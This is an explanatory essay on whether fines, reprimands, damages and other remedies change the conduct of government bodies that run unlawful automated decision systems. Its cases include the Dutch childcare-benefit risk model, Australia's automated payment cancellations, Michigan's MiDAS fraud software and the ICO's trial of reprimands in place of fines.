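# Enforcing AI rules against government bodies: which sanctions and remedies change conduct

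## Why is it harder to sanction a government body than a company?

An enforcer has fewer ways to penalise a ministry than a company, even though laws on data protection and discrimination generally bind either one when it is the deployer, the organisation that uses an automated system in its own work. Government bodies use automated systems, meaning any software that makes or shapes official decisions, to pick out benefit claims for fraud checks, set payments, match faces and screen travellers. Some of these systems apply a fixed formula, while others use machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from past cases.

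In the Netherlands, the benefits office of the Tax Administration used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefit. Developers had built the model from weighted risk indicators and examples of correct and incorrect applications. From March 2016 to October 2018, one indicator used the applicant's nationality. In November 2021 the national data-protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the Minister of Finance €2.75 million for this and two other unlawful uses of nationality data. State Secretary van Huffelen told the lower house of parliament that she found the fine very painful and would not contest it (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021). By then the model had been out of use for more than a year.

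The state had fined itself over a model it no longer used. Which remedies, if any, make a government body stop, repair or abandon an unlawful system? Why might a fine work less well on a ministry than on a company?

### How a fine is supposed to work

The usual reasoning about fines comes from the economist Gary Becker, who published it in 1968. In the reprinted text, Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, argued that offenders do not differ from other people in their basic motives, only in their costs and benefits. Let Y be the income from an offence, p the chance of conviction, f the punishment in money terms and U the value the offender places on a given income. The expected value of offending is then

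p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

and a person offends when this exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in elsewhere. For someone indifferent to risk it boils down to a comparison of two numbers: breaking the rule pays when the extra gain, g, is larger than p × f. Take a company that faces a 10% chance of a 1 million fine. Its expected penalty is 100,000. If skipping a legally required check saves it 80,000, it does the check; if skipping saves 150,000, it skips.

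An enforcer can raise either the probability of conviction (p) or the severity of the punishment (f). Raising p requires investigators and courts, and imprisonment requires guards and buildings. A fine costs society almost nothing because someone else receives what the offender loses. Becker put its social cost at "about zero, as befits a transfer payment". Large fines therefore appeal to a regulator with a small staff.

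The *Post-implementation review* (2024) by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, extends this reasoning to organisations and counts legal costs and reputational damage as part of the penalty. Even for companies, the fine is only part of the deterrent. The ICO cites a 1988 model that Harrington developed to explain why firms mostly obeyed environmental rules even though inspections were few and fines limited. Compliance was often cheap, and bad publicity may also have helped deter violations.

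### What fails when the offender is a public body

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, went through the calculation for government agencies and found trouble on every side of it.

Agencies and companies gain different things from breaking a rule. An agency has no profit to protect. Its managers answer to elected officials, voters and professional peers, and they balance legal duties against other goals, such as keeping a service affordable. But they can still gain by not complying. A company can often pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, whereas an agency manager has to win political support for the extra spending, so the same fix can be harder for the agency to fund.

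A regulator can use penalties to threaten a company's survival, and if the company goes under, a more law-abiding competitor can take its place. Konisky and Teodoro point out that the US Environmental Protection Agency could hardly threaten to put the Navy out of business. The public that the regulator serves also pays for any fine on an agency.

The chance of a penalty may be lower too. Regulators sometimes depend on the agency's services, or see its managers as fellow public servants, and they have more reason to expect that a penalty will not survive an appeal. (In US environmental data the two political scientists did find more violations by public bodies and fewer severe penalties.)

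A government body may also be able to change the law that binds it. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, lost a series of administrative disputes and court cases over its Tellico Dam under environmental and endangered-species laws, then obtained an exemption from the legislature. Companies lobby for exemptions too, but Konisky and Teodoro expect agencies to succeed more often. This advantage belongs mainly to national governments and their allies. A town council that dislikes a data-protection statute is in roughly the same position as a firm. In *Can the government regulate itself?* (National Affairs, 1977), Wilson and Rachal pointed out that some public goals require one agency to change another's behaviour, and they were pessimistic about whether it could.

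Another difficulty, for companies as well as government bodies, is that a penalty acts mostly on an organisation's willingness to follow a rule. Becker's account assumes that somebody weighs the rule against the gain from breaking it. According to OECD guidance that the ICO cites, compliance also depends on whether the organisation knows and understands the rule and is able to follow it.

Australian officials once had to cut or cancel the income support of job seekers who persistently missed compulsory tasks without a reasonable excuse. An amendment of April 2022 gave officials discretion and required them to consider the person's circumstances first. The employment department had developed the amendment itself, but its software went on cancelling payments automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, the national complaints watchdog, counted 964 people whose payments the software had cancelled,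 and concluded in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that the cancellations were unlawful.

The threat of a fine might have led to more testing, but it could not have deterred managers from an error they had not yet found. They did have a choice from March 2024, when the department had draft advice about the legal risk, but it did not pause the cancellations until July. According to InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*, the Ombudsman found that the department appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers rather than carry it itself. A penalty could have made a difference during those months, provided that it left the department worse off.

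### Who pays a fine of 1 million?

Whether a financial sanction costs a government body anything depends on where the money comes from and where it goes. Suppose a government body owes 1 million (an invented figure) for running an unlawful system.

| Route of the money | Who ends up worse off | Who ends up better off |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A ministry pays the treasury, which then tops up the ministry's budget by 1 million | Nobody | Nobody |
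| (b) A ministry with a fixed budget pays the treasury and closes a helpline that cost 1 million a year | The helpline's callers | Taxpayers in general |
| (c) A city pays the national treasury | The city's residents, through higher local taxes or fewer services | Taxpayers in the whole country |
| (d) A ministry pays 1,000 victims 1,000 each | Taxpayers if the treasury tops up the budget, service users if not | The victims |

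Case (a) is the pure form of a circular fine, which a public body pays into the public purse that funds it. Becker liked fines because one party's loss is another's gain, but here the two parties are the same, so there is neither loss nor gain. To reflect this, his condition needs an extra term, r, for the share of the fine that returns to the body through its budget. The expected penalty is then p × (1 − r) × f. If r is one half, a regulator has to double the fine to get the same effect. If r is 1, as in case (a), the expected penalty is zero however large the fine is.

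In case (b) the state is still paying itself, but the fine hurts the ministry and the callers, some of whom the unlawful system may already have harmed. In case (c) nearly all the money leaves the city for good. If a twentieth of the country's taxpayers live there and share equally in the proceeds, residents get back 50,000 of their million. A city council therefore has more reason to fear a national fine than a ministry does, unless national grants replace the lost money.

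In case (d), the victims get their money whether or not the ministry's budget recovers, so the payment can repair harm without deterring anyone. The official who approved the system pays nothing in any of the four cases.

In a second Dutch case, the same regulator fined the Tax Administration €3.7 million in April 2022 over its blacklist of people it suspected of fraud. Professor Verbon objected in the tax publication Nextens that the money would only move within the same ministry, and that the next budget would probably restore it. According to the government's written answer to an MP, in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2022), the fine came out of the Tax Administration's budget, which is part of the Finance Ministry's, and the Justice Ministry would book it as income. Contrary to Verbon's claim, then, the money left the Finance Ministry, but it stayed within the state.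 The answer does not settle whether a later budget reimbursed the Tax Administration, which is the difference between cases (a) and (b).

The MP, Inge van Dijk, had also asked whether the government would set the money aside for taxpayers' legal protection, a step towards case (d). State Secretary Van Rij did not commit to this. He said the cabinet could propose uses for the money and would decide on them together with parliament.

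### The other remedies

A fine is a sum that a regulator or court orders an offender to pay, normally to the state, as punishment for something already done. A periodic penalty payment falls due for each day or other period in which a body fails to obey an order, so the body owes nothing if it obeys.

Regulators have tools that don't involve payment. A reprimand is a formal finding, usually published, that a body broke the law. If it works, it does so through embarrassment and the attention of senior people. A stop order is binding and requires the body to end a practice, or bring it into line with the law, by a set date. Somebody then has to check that this happened.

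Governments also write internal rules for their departments. The US federal government, for instance, has a category called high-impact AI for systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The body that enforces such rules and the department that breaks them may answer to the same president or prime minister.

An audit examines how a body runs a programme or system, and ends in findings and usually recommendations. Audit offices do this from outside the department, while an inspector general audits and investigates it from inside and reports to both its head and the legislature. Auditors can normally recommend changes but cannot order them. Australia's Ombudsman, who handles complaints, worked under the same limit. He found the cancellations contrary to law and made seven recommendations, all of which DEWR accepted in its *Secretary’s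 statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025).

A court can issue an injunction, which orders a government body to do something or stop doing it. A body that disobeys is in contempt of court, and the court can punish it or pressure it to comply. But governments can appeal, and a court may grant a stay, which suspends an order or decision until the appeal is over. Even without a stay, appeals take time. South Africa's High Court found the automated vetting of applicants for a social grant unconstitutional, but the government's appeal had not yet been heard when the legal scholar Mark Gaffley described the case in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

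Damages are money that a court orders a body to pay the people it harmed, as in case (d). To win damages, victims must know that a system wronged them and be able to prove their losses.

The remaining remedies target individual officials. An employer can discipline or dismiss an official, a prosecutor can bring charges, and in some places a victim can sue the official personally. These remedies come closest to Becker's model because the person who makes the decision also bears the penalty. But the employer can remove the financial penalty by paying any damages the official owes with public money.

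### When does a remedy count as having worked?

Payment of a fine or acceptance of a recommendation shows only that the body responded. Four questions get closer to its conduct.

An announcement that a system has stopped or changed is weak evidence that it has. After the Australian department paused cancellations in July 2024, another 45 job seekers lost payments automatically under a neighbouring provision, which the department did not pause until September.

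A government body can switch off a system without repaying the people it has already harmed. In the Australian case, repairing the harm was a large enough matter that the Commonwealth Ombudsman devoted much of a second investigation, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), to it.

A practice that was stopped may return, perhaps under another name. The Dutch benefits office began developing a successor to its risk model in 2020 and tried it on 500 applications for rent benefit. Van Huffelen assured parliament that the new model had no variable weights and did not learn its boundaries from past applications. A claim like that needs checking once the system is in use, when attention has moved on.

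Whether the remedy caused the change in conduct is the hardest of the four questions, because the body is often under pressure from journalists, MPs and lawsuits at the same time. The ICO listed causality first among the difficulties in judging its own policy towards public bodies. It asked officials what would have happened without the policy, which is reasonable, but the answer then rests on their opinion.

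The Dutch office stopped using nationality in the risk model in October 2018 and retired the model in July 2020. The fine came in November 2021, so it cannot have caused either change, though an earlier fear of a fine might have. The regulator's investigation report is a more plausible cause of the model's retirement, since it also came out in July 2020 and van Huffelen told the Tweede Kamer that she had used it to push improvements through.

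## Do public bodies change their conduct when they have to pay?

The Dutch fine came too late to test whether payment changes conduct, but there are better tests outside data protection. American legal scholars have argued for decades over whether lawsuits for damages improve the behaviour of police forces and other public bodies, and researchers have compared public and private polluters under the same environmental laws. There is also a test involving an automated system in Michigan, where the state paid $20 million to people its software had wrongly accused of benefit fraud.

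### Votes or dollars?

Legal scholars disagree about what motivates officials. Levinson (2000), in *Making Government Pay*, argued that governments respond to political incentives, not market ones. Damages leave a company's owners poorer, which gives them a reason to prevent the next lawsuit. Officials do not own the treasury, so damages paid from it matter to them only if they lose votes or support as a result. They may lose neither, since each taxpayer's share of the bill is tiny and some taxpayers may approve of what the official did.

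Schwartz (2016), in *How Governments Pay*, cites Levinson's example of a police official who lets officers use illegal chokeholds until the damages outweigh the benefit of less crime. A minister who wins votes by using software to catch benefit cheats can likewise treat damages paid to wrongly accused people as a running cost of the programme. Levinson thought making governments pay was as likely to have perverse results as beneficial ones.

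*In Defense of Making Government Pay* (Gilles 2001) takes the other side, arguing that damages, though paid in dollars, "translate into the political currency that moves political actors" (quoted in Schwartz). A lawsuit can reveal facts that an agency had kept quiet, and it attracts bad press and publicly fixes blame on particular officials. On this view, the sum matters mostly because it draws attention.

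Gilles also answered the common objection that police who fear damages will do less useful work. Qualified immunity normally protects American officials from damages unless they violated clearly established rights. Gilles argued that conduct bad enough to lose this protection has no social value, so no lawsuit can deter too much of it. The argument is weaker for fraud detection, because checking claims has value and some checks will go wrong however careful the office is. An office that fears damages might check claims more carefully, or it might check fewer of them.

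Both scholars expect officials to respond to political trouble, but they disagree about whether paying damages reliably causes it. Both views suggest that a payment will change little if nobody notices it or if the responsible officials have left by the time it is due.

The legal scholar Peter Schuck, whom Schwartz also quotes, pointed to obstacles inside the agency. Managers may tolerate illegal behaviour to keep up morale or because it serves the programme's goals, and when they do order a change, front-line staff may resist it. Staff resistance should be less of an obstacle with software, because a manager can change one program instead of persuading thousands of employees. But in Australia, the software kept working the same way after the law on cancelling benefits changed.

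### Public and private polluters

A fair comparison between public bodies and companies requires that both do the same work under the same rules. Konisky and Teodoro found such cases under two American laws. For the Clean Air Act, they used records from 2000 to 2011 to compare 346 public power plants with 2,756 private ones, and 186 public hospitals with 823 private ones. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they compared the 3,797 public and 480 private water utilities that served at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Their statistical models controlled for size, past violations and local income, among other things.

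| What they measured | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air rules in a given year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority air violations, usually of core pollution standards | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test or report on drinking water | 29% more | Yes |
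| Any punitive measure after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| A fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal enforcement after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

These percentages are relative, so the 9% in the first row amounts to about one extra rule-breaking facility in every hundred. The 29% is probably the most informative figure about management. A utility can break a health standard because its river is dirty, but a missed water sample or a late report is usually the fault of the people who run it.

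The evidence on penalties is weaker than the evidence on violations. Only the result for fines is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the water result still counts because their data cover nearly every facility rather than a sample. This defence is weak because complete data remove the risk of an unlucky sample, but chance could still produce a 3% gap between two groups of utilities. When they widened the air comparison to all large facilities in every industry, public ones still broke the rules more often, but the difference was no longer significant.

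In *Environmental Regulation*, a short policy brief, Teodoro and Konisky (2015) attributed the gap to politics and looked for political remedies, such as subsidies for compliance, stronger agency leadership and different incentives for regulators. The figures measure only how often public bodies break rules and how often regulators punish them, not what happens after the punishment, so they don't establish that penalties are ineffective against public bodies.

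The economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson measured that response at facilities regulated under the Clean Water Act, which limits what a facility may discharge. According to *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, a summary of their work by the University of Kansas's Institute for Policy & Social Research, they used monthly data from September 1997 to January 2016 on 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities in six states. Of the government facilities, 1,346 were municipal sewage works, and the other 441 included public hospitals and power plants. One of their methods, a fixed-effects regression, compares each facility with itself at other times, which removes the effect of lasting differences between facilities, such as an old sewage works and a new power plant.

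Earnhart and Jacobson found that government facilities committed fewer violations after an enforcement action against them, but detected no effect at private facilities.

Both findings can be true, since the first study measures the level of violations and the second measures the change after enforcement. Suppose a city's plant commits ten violations a year and a company's plant commits six. The year after a regulator takes action against both, the city's plant commits eight and the company's still commits six. The city's plant commits more violations in both years, but it is the only one that improved.

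The result is hard to reconcile with the theory that Konisky and Teodoro started from, that penalties affect agencies less than firms. There are at least two possible explanations for why the firms did not respond. The KU Institute for Policy & Social Research suggests that the enforcement actions may have been too weak to change private conduct. Alternatively, firms may have feared penalties enough to do what they could to comply beforehand, so that an actual penalty changed little. The study cannot rule this out because it tests only how a facility responds to action against itself.

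Some of the improvement at government facilities might also have happened without enforcement. Regulators tend to step in when a facility is doing unusually badly, and a very bad month is often followed by a better one anyway. The economists' results imply that factors outside managers' control affect violations at sewage works, which makes such swings more likely there.

The studies' findings differ on other points. Municipal sewage works faced enforcement more often than private facilities, but regulators fined public air polluters less often than private ones. Sewage works were also more diligent about reporting than private facilities, while public drinking-water utilities were less so. The government hospitals and power plants in the Clean Water Act data committed fewer discharge violations than private facilities. Whether public bodies break rules more often than private ones therefore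 depends on the rule and the kind of body.

The lesson that a public body can respond to enforcement probably carries over to automated systems, at least for local government. In Konisky and Teodoro's data, local governments owned 302 of the 346 public power plants and 3,605 of the 3,797 public water utilities. A city that runs a fraud model is in a similar position when a national regulator enforces rules against it, but a finance ministry is not. The data include too few federal facilities to show much about how national bodies respond to penalties.

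Measurement is harder to carry over to AI rules. A sewage works must report against the numerical limits in its permit, so a regulator can spot a violation, act, and check the next reports for a change. A benefits office has no such limit on how many claimants its software may wrongly flag, and perhaps nobody counts them. If a regulator cannot see the violations, a penalty is unlikely, and neither the office nor the regulator can tell whether it worked.

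The enforcement actions in the Clean Water Act study were legal and administrative punishments in general, not specifically financial ones, and the summary suggests that non-financial and institutional forces may explain why government managers responded. The study is good evidence that enforcement works on some public bodies, but much weaker evidence that making them pay does.

### Does the bill reach the department?

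Schwartz points out that, whichever side of the theoretical dispute is right, it matters whether the department itself pays. A police chief who gains politically from aggressive policing has a financial loss to weigh against that gain only if the money for lawsuits comes out of the department's budget rather than the city's.

Schwartz asked 140 American jurisdictions, half with the country's largest police forces and half with small or medium ones, how they paid settlements and judgments in lawsuits against their police. One hundred answered, including 62 of the 70 with the largest forces. Individual officers almost never pay, and many commentators had assumed that the money usually came from general city, county or state funds.

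Of the 62 largest forces, 36 contributed something to the cost of lawsuits against them, but budget rules cancelled the effect for at least 11 of those. Adding the 26 that contributed nothing leaves at least 37 forces, or 60%, with no financial stake in the lawsuits.

Chicago's budgeting cancelled the financial effect of lawsuits on its police. From 2012 to 2014 the city put an average of $16.5 million a year into the police budget for lawsuits. The lawsuits cost more than $52 million a year, and the city paid the difference. The police could not have spent any savings on other things either, so they had no financial reason to reduce lawsuits. A former city lawyer recalled that higher police liability meant less money to screen poor children for lead poisoning. These children depended on a different service from the one at fault, unlike the helpline's callers in case (b) of the earlier table.

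The Minnesota State Patrol, by contrast, had to find the money in its own budget and put equipment purchases and hiring on hold. In the earlier formula, r (the share of a penalty that comes back through the budget) was close to 1 for additional lawsuits in Chicago and close to 0 in Minnesota, although both forces formally paid from their own budgets.

Schwartz found only thin evidence on whether losing money changes behaviour. Thirteen police forces that paid their own lawsuit costs said those costs affected their budgets, and Schwartz reached officials connected with six of them. Officials in California and Los Angeles said the cost encouraged them to reduce risks, though the one in Los Angeles thought it influenced managers and not officers on the street. Officials in Minnesota, Illinois and Ohio said they would try to reduce risks anyway. Albuquerque's risk manager valued the arrangement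 because it made the police aware of what lawsuits cost and created political pressure, but thought other methods could do the same.

These statements come from officials who had good reason to sound conscientious, and a sample of six is very small. The US Justice Department found a pattern of excessive force in Albuquerque and of unlawful searches at stations of the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, although both forces felt the cost of lawsuits. The financial pressure may have had some effect there, but it did not prevent serious and repeated misconduct.

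Charging the police budget may do some good even where the police lose no money. The budget director in Memphis said it gave departments a better idea of what their lawsuits cost. A force that overspends also has to explain itself to the council, which can be uncomfortable even if the council always pays. This is close to what Gilles had in mind, although nobody has shown that the discomfort leads to better policing.

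Schwartz found stronger signs of change among small police forces that relied on outside insurance. After a run of lawsuits, an insurer may demand that a town retrain its officers, change a policy or dismiss someone, and may withdraw cover if the town refuses. Some forces lost their cover and closed. Insurers can make this threat because they do not have to win elections, and because a county sheriff can take over from a small-town force. The threat is less credible against a large city such as New York, which could hardly disband its police department.

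An insurer also tells the town what to change, which the town would not learn from a demand for money alone. For example, an insurer could refuse to cover a town's fraud-detection software until someone has tested it. But large governments generally cover their own losses, so this is unlikely to work for a national benefits agency. For large bodies, Schwartz proposed experimenting with budgets instead. A city could make its police pay when lawsuits cost more than expected, or it could keep paying centrally and give the force extra money if the cost fell below a set amount. Such a reward avoids one problem with fines, which a force can pass on to the public by cutting services.

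### Michigan's fraud software

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency ran a $47 million computer system called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). In October 2013, MiDAS began deciding fraud cases by itself, which the state calls auto-adjudication. It also reviewed six years of earlier claims, so some accusations concerned benefits dating back to 2007. Officials then took money from the accused, including wages and tax refunds. The plaintiffs said the agency had done this without due process, meaning a fair procedure before taking their property.

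According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, the state acknowledged that MiDAS was wrong in 93% of cases when no human reviewed its findings. The article also reports that the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false. That share is much lower, but the state expected the count to rise, and it covered all fraud findings from the period, including those a human had reviewed.

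The payment came from *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action that three men brought in 2015 on behalf of everyone in the same position. The State of Michigan (2022) describes two Michigan Supreme Court rulings that affected the amount. In April 2019 the court allowed the case to proceed, but only for people whose money the state had first taken on or after 9 March 2015. That excluded most of the period in which MiDAS had been deciding cases. In July 2022 the court held that the plaintiffs could seek damages from the state for allegedly violating its constitution.

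The state settled for $20 million three months later, after a mediator had reviewed records of how much the agency had seized and how much it had already refunded. A judge gave final approval in January 2024. Class members received more than they had lost, and those who had suffered a traumatic event because of the accusation were to receive substantially more.

However, the class was small, at approximately 3,000 people according to Carr (2024) in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reported that the agency had at first estimated that the automatic findings affected more than 40,000 people. The settlement therefore paid about one affected person in thirteen, at an average of roughly $6,700 before legal costs. Compensating all 40,000 at that rate would have cost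 some $267 million, although the state had already refunded money to some of them. The time limit affected the amount Michigan paid more than the number of people harmed did.

The payment cannot have stopped the agency's automatic accusations, because the practice had been over for seven years when the state agreed to pay. The State of Michigan's *Wrongful Unemployment Class Action Settlement Deadlines Approach in Early April* (2023) dates the findings in the case to the period between 1 October 2013 and 31 August 2015. The judge gave final approval 15 months after the state agreed to pay. The prospect of having to pay is a more plausible cause, because the lawsuit began in the year the practice ended. But in 2015 the state did not know that it could owe damages under its own constitution, since the court settled that only in 2022. Other pressures may have mattered more, and the sequence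 of events alone is not enough to separate their effects.

The payment could have caused later reforms, since MiDAS stayed in use after the automatic findings ended. When the state announced the settlement in October 2022, the agency's director, Julia Dale, listed upcoming changes to the system, more than 62,000 waivers for people who owed money back to the agency, and new ethics and security rules for staff. According to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*, Dale also announced in 2022 that the state would spend $78 million to replace MiDAS.

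The timing fits, but the agency had other reasons to act. It had paid billions to actual fraudsters during the COVID-19 pandemic, and its computer system was about ten years old. A later audit criticised it for more than $245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes. Such criticism pushes an agency towards more fraud detection. If Levinson is right that officials follow political incentives, a director has to weigh the embarrassment of a settlement over false accusations against that of making improper payments.

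The payment did not obviously hurt the agency either. SBAM's *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022) reported that the settlement depended on a special appropriation, which the legislature passed in September 2022. Lawmakers therefore gave the state new money to pay the settlement, much as Chicago did for its police.

The political damage that Gilles expected is also hard to find. Paying gave the officials in charge a chance to take credit for fixing a problem they had inherited. The scandal unfolded under Governor Rick Snyder, but Gretchen Whitmer was governor by the time of the settlement, and Dale had taken over the agency only in late 2021. The attorney general, Dana Nessel, could present the payment as honouring a commitment to people whom their government had falsely accused, and the plaintiffs' lawyer praised the state for being willing to put things right.

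A separate lawsuit over the same software may have done more for the people accused of fraud through its use. According to InsuranceNewsNet, a lawyer in that case expected the settlement to entitle more than 35,000 of them to reversals of their fraud findings and, in many cases, refunds. That would be more than ten times the number of people who received money from the $20 million. Those remedies required the agency to review and correct its decisions, which a payment alone does not.

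If the *Bauserman* case deters anyone, the July 2022 ruling is the more likely cause. It showed other Michigan agencies that people may be able to claim damages when an agency violates their constitutional rights, and an agency can consider that before it switches a system on. The 2019 ruling weakens this deterrent, because people who do not learn of the seizure in time, or do not sue soon enough, may get nothing.

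## Where can public bodies be fined, and what did Britain learn by nearly stopping?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, imposes much the same duties in every country it covers. But Article 83(7) lets each country decide "whether and to what extent" its regulator may fine public bodies.

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its Parliament chose to allow fines against public bodies. In June 2022 the ICO, the British regulator, almost stopped imposing them for two years to see whether other methods would work better.

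### From zero to €10 million

The ICO compared 30 European countries that apply the GDPR. Eleven of them (37%) impose no fines on public bodies, including France, Germany, Spain and Austria. Ten (33%) have a lower maximum for public bodies than for companies. Eight (27%), including the Netherlands, Italy and Portugal, have no special rule, so a ministry faces the same maximum as a company. The ICO could not classify Slovenia, which had recently changed its law.

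This is why the Dutch regulator could fine the Minister of Finance. If a French ministry had misused nationality data in the same way, the French regulator could have found a breach and ordered changes, but could not have fined it.

The reduced maximums vary widely. The ICO's *Post-implementation review annexes* (2024) lists €10 million for Greece, €1 million for Ireland and €50,000 for Malta, but the figures come from law-firm guides, one of them from 2019, so some may be out of date. A Maltese ministry with a 10% chance of receiving the maximum fine has an expected penalty of only €5,000, however bad the breach is, which is unlikely to affect its decision to use fraud-detection software that is supposed to save millions.

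Fines on public bodies tend to be small even where the law allows them. The law firm CMS, which the ICO cites, counted 191 fines on public bodies and educational institutions in 24 countries by 2023, totalling a little over €24 million, an average of roughly €126,000. The largest, €4.3 million, went to Portugal's statistics institute for several breaches in the 2021 census, including failing to tell people that the questions about religion and health were voluntary.

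The ICO found no clear pattern in how countries made their choice. It compared only their laws, not how their public bodies behaved, so its comparison doesn't show whether French ministries handle data better or worse than Dutch ones. Some countries outside Europe are moving in the opposite direction to Britain. South Korea raised its maximum fine for public institutions without revenue to 2 billion won, about £1.1 million.

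EU regulators may soon fine more often too. In September 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, put new guidelines out for consultation. A regulator would start from a "strong presumption" in favour of a fine unless the infringement is minor. The regulator would first have to check that the law permits a fine, so the French exemption would presumably survive. In the Netherlands or Italy, the presumption would seem to apply to ministries as well as companies.

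### Seven years over €1,000

A country that exempts public bodies from fines has to decide which bodies are public. In 2019 a Belgian father complained that his child's school had used a digital platform to survey pupils about their well-being without telling parents first. The school belonged to a private non-profit association that runs schools with public subsidies. The association argued that it was a public body, and Belgium exempts public bodies from data-protection fines.

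Rijo (2026), in *Zuid-Kempen school group faces 1,000 euro GDPR fine after EU adviser's view*, reported that the regulator fined the association €2,000 in June 2020, then €1,000 in March 2021 after a court told the regulator to reconsider. The same court annulled the new fine. Belgium's Court of Cassation overturned that judgment, but the lower court annulled the fine again. In 2025 the Court of Cassation asked the EU's Court of Justice for guidance in case C-458/25.

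On 10 September 2026 Advocate General Manuel Campos Sánchez-Bordona, who advises the EU judges, concluded that Belgian law cannot protect the association from a fine. His opinion does not bind the judges, who had not ruled when Rijo wrote about it at the end of September.

If the judges agree with him, Belgium will be able to fine a private organisation that does public work with public money, but not a state body doing the same work. Governments pay private organisations to run many services, so the ruling could affect who is liable when software in one of those services breaks the law. The exemption covers only fines, though. The Belgian regulator had also ordered the association to bring its data processing into line with the law, and it could have given a ministry the same order.

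### The same choice in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives national governments a similar choice. Article 99(8) requires each country to set rules on the extent to which regulators may fine its public bodies. This is a little firmer than the GDPR, because countries must write a rule and the Act omits the GDPR's word "whether". But the wording does not obviously prevent a country from setting the extent at zero. A benefits office could then be exempt from fines under both laws for the same unlawful system.

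The EU set low maximum fines for its own institutions in Article 100 of the AI Act. The European Data Protection Supervisor, their watchdog, may fine them up to €1.5 million for using a prohibited kind of AI and up to €750,000 for other breaches. Large companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited AI, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, whichever is higher in each case.

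Fines on EU institutions go into the EU's general budget, which also funds those institutions. Under Article 100, a fine must also not affect an institution's effective operation. The fines are almost purely circular, so most of the deterrent would have to come from the embarrassment of receiving one.

### Britain's trial

In Britain the regulator, not the legislature, chose to limit fines on public bodies. The Information Commissioner, John Edwards, kept the power to fine them but announced that he would use it only in the "most egregious cases". He argued that a fine often comes out of the budget for public services, so people affected by a breach "get punished twice". A ministry might, for example, close a helpline to pay its fine.

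Edwards planned to replace fines with more warnings, enforcement notices (the British form of stop order) and published reprimands. The ICO would also work with senior officials to prevent breaches. In practice, this help went to central government. ICO staff joined meetings of a network of chief operating officers from 11 departments and agencies, and surveyed them about what they had learned from other bodies' reprimands. Councils, hospitals and police forces also benefited from the lower fines but got little of this help.

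The ICO issued 77 reprimands during the trial, 60 of them to public bodies. Those 60 were 54% more than public bodies had received in the previous two years, although the pandemic may have lowered the earlier number.

The ICO says it also imposed four fines on public bodies, totalling £1.2 million, and that the total could have been £23.2 million without the policy. These figures cover twelve cases, of which four ended in a smaller fine and eight in a reprimand. Three of the twelve cases ended after the trial did, including the one with the largest fine, £750,000 for the Police Service of Northern Ireland. The £23.2 million includes £10 million that the ICO would have fined the Department for Education because a third party had used the department's database of learners' records for commercial purposes. The ICO issued a reprimand instead.

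| Cases counted | Fines without the policy (estimate) | Fines imposed |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve cases in the ICO's total | £23.2 million | £1.23 million |
| The nine that ended during the trial | £15.3 million | £0.48 million |
| Those nine without the Department for Education | £5.3 million | £0.48 million |

Even the £5.3 million may be too high, because the estimates are mostly fines that the ICO had proposed, and bodies can argue against a proposed fine before it becomes final. The ICO had considered fining the London borough of Hackney £1.35 million, for example, but later dropped two of its four findings. The policy still removed most of the money by any of these counts.

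Most of the reprimands were for mundane failures. The most common, with 21 cases, was disclosing personal data to someone who should not have had it. Four of those cases involved emails that revealed the recipients to one another. Another 13 reprimands concerned people's requests to see their own data. The trial is therefore better evidence about careless data handling than about automated decisions.

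The ICO issued fewer enforcement notices than it had expected, partly, it said, because of the kinds of cases it received. Most of the bodies it reprimanded were therefore under no binding order to change. One of the few notices went to the Home Office, the interior ministry, in March 2024. The ICO found that the Home Office had not properly assessed the privacy risks of a pilot scheme that tracked up to 600 migrants with GPS ankle tags. The pilot had already ended in December 2023, but the notice ordered the Home Office to correct its policies and privacy information for the data it still held. The ICO separately warned that tracking people again on the same basis would break the law.

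### Central government took notice

Much of the evidence about the trial's effects comes from data protection officers, the employees who advise a body on data-protection law and monitor whether it complies. In July 2024 the ICO surveyed 22 of them in central government. Fourteen worked in UK departments and eight in the devolved administrations, mostly Northern Ireland's.

Sixteen of the 22 frequently read the published reprimands, and 20 thought they were important for sharing lessons. Ten said their organisation had introduced or improved procedures because of the ICO's policy. Eight said the ICO's greater engagement had improved compliance, but another eight saw no change.

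Several officers said that senior managers hate public criticism. One whose organisation had received a reprimand thought it worked better than a fine, which "would just be paid" because paying is less work than fixing the problem. This is the opposite of what Becker's model predicts for a company, and makes sense only if the money does not matter much to the people who decide.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays many of Britain's benefits, told the ICO that a fine would not have directly reduced its front-line services, since the law obliges it to serve everyone who qualifies. It would have had to find the money elsewhere, ultimately from the Treasury. That resembles case (a) in the earlier table, in which the budget recovers and nobody loses. Officers in the devolved administrations said their fines go to the Treasury in London and the money does not come back, which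 is more like case (c).

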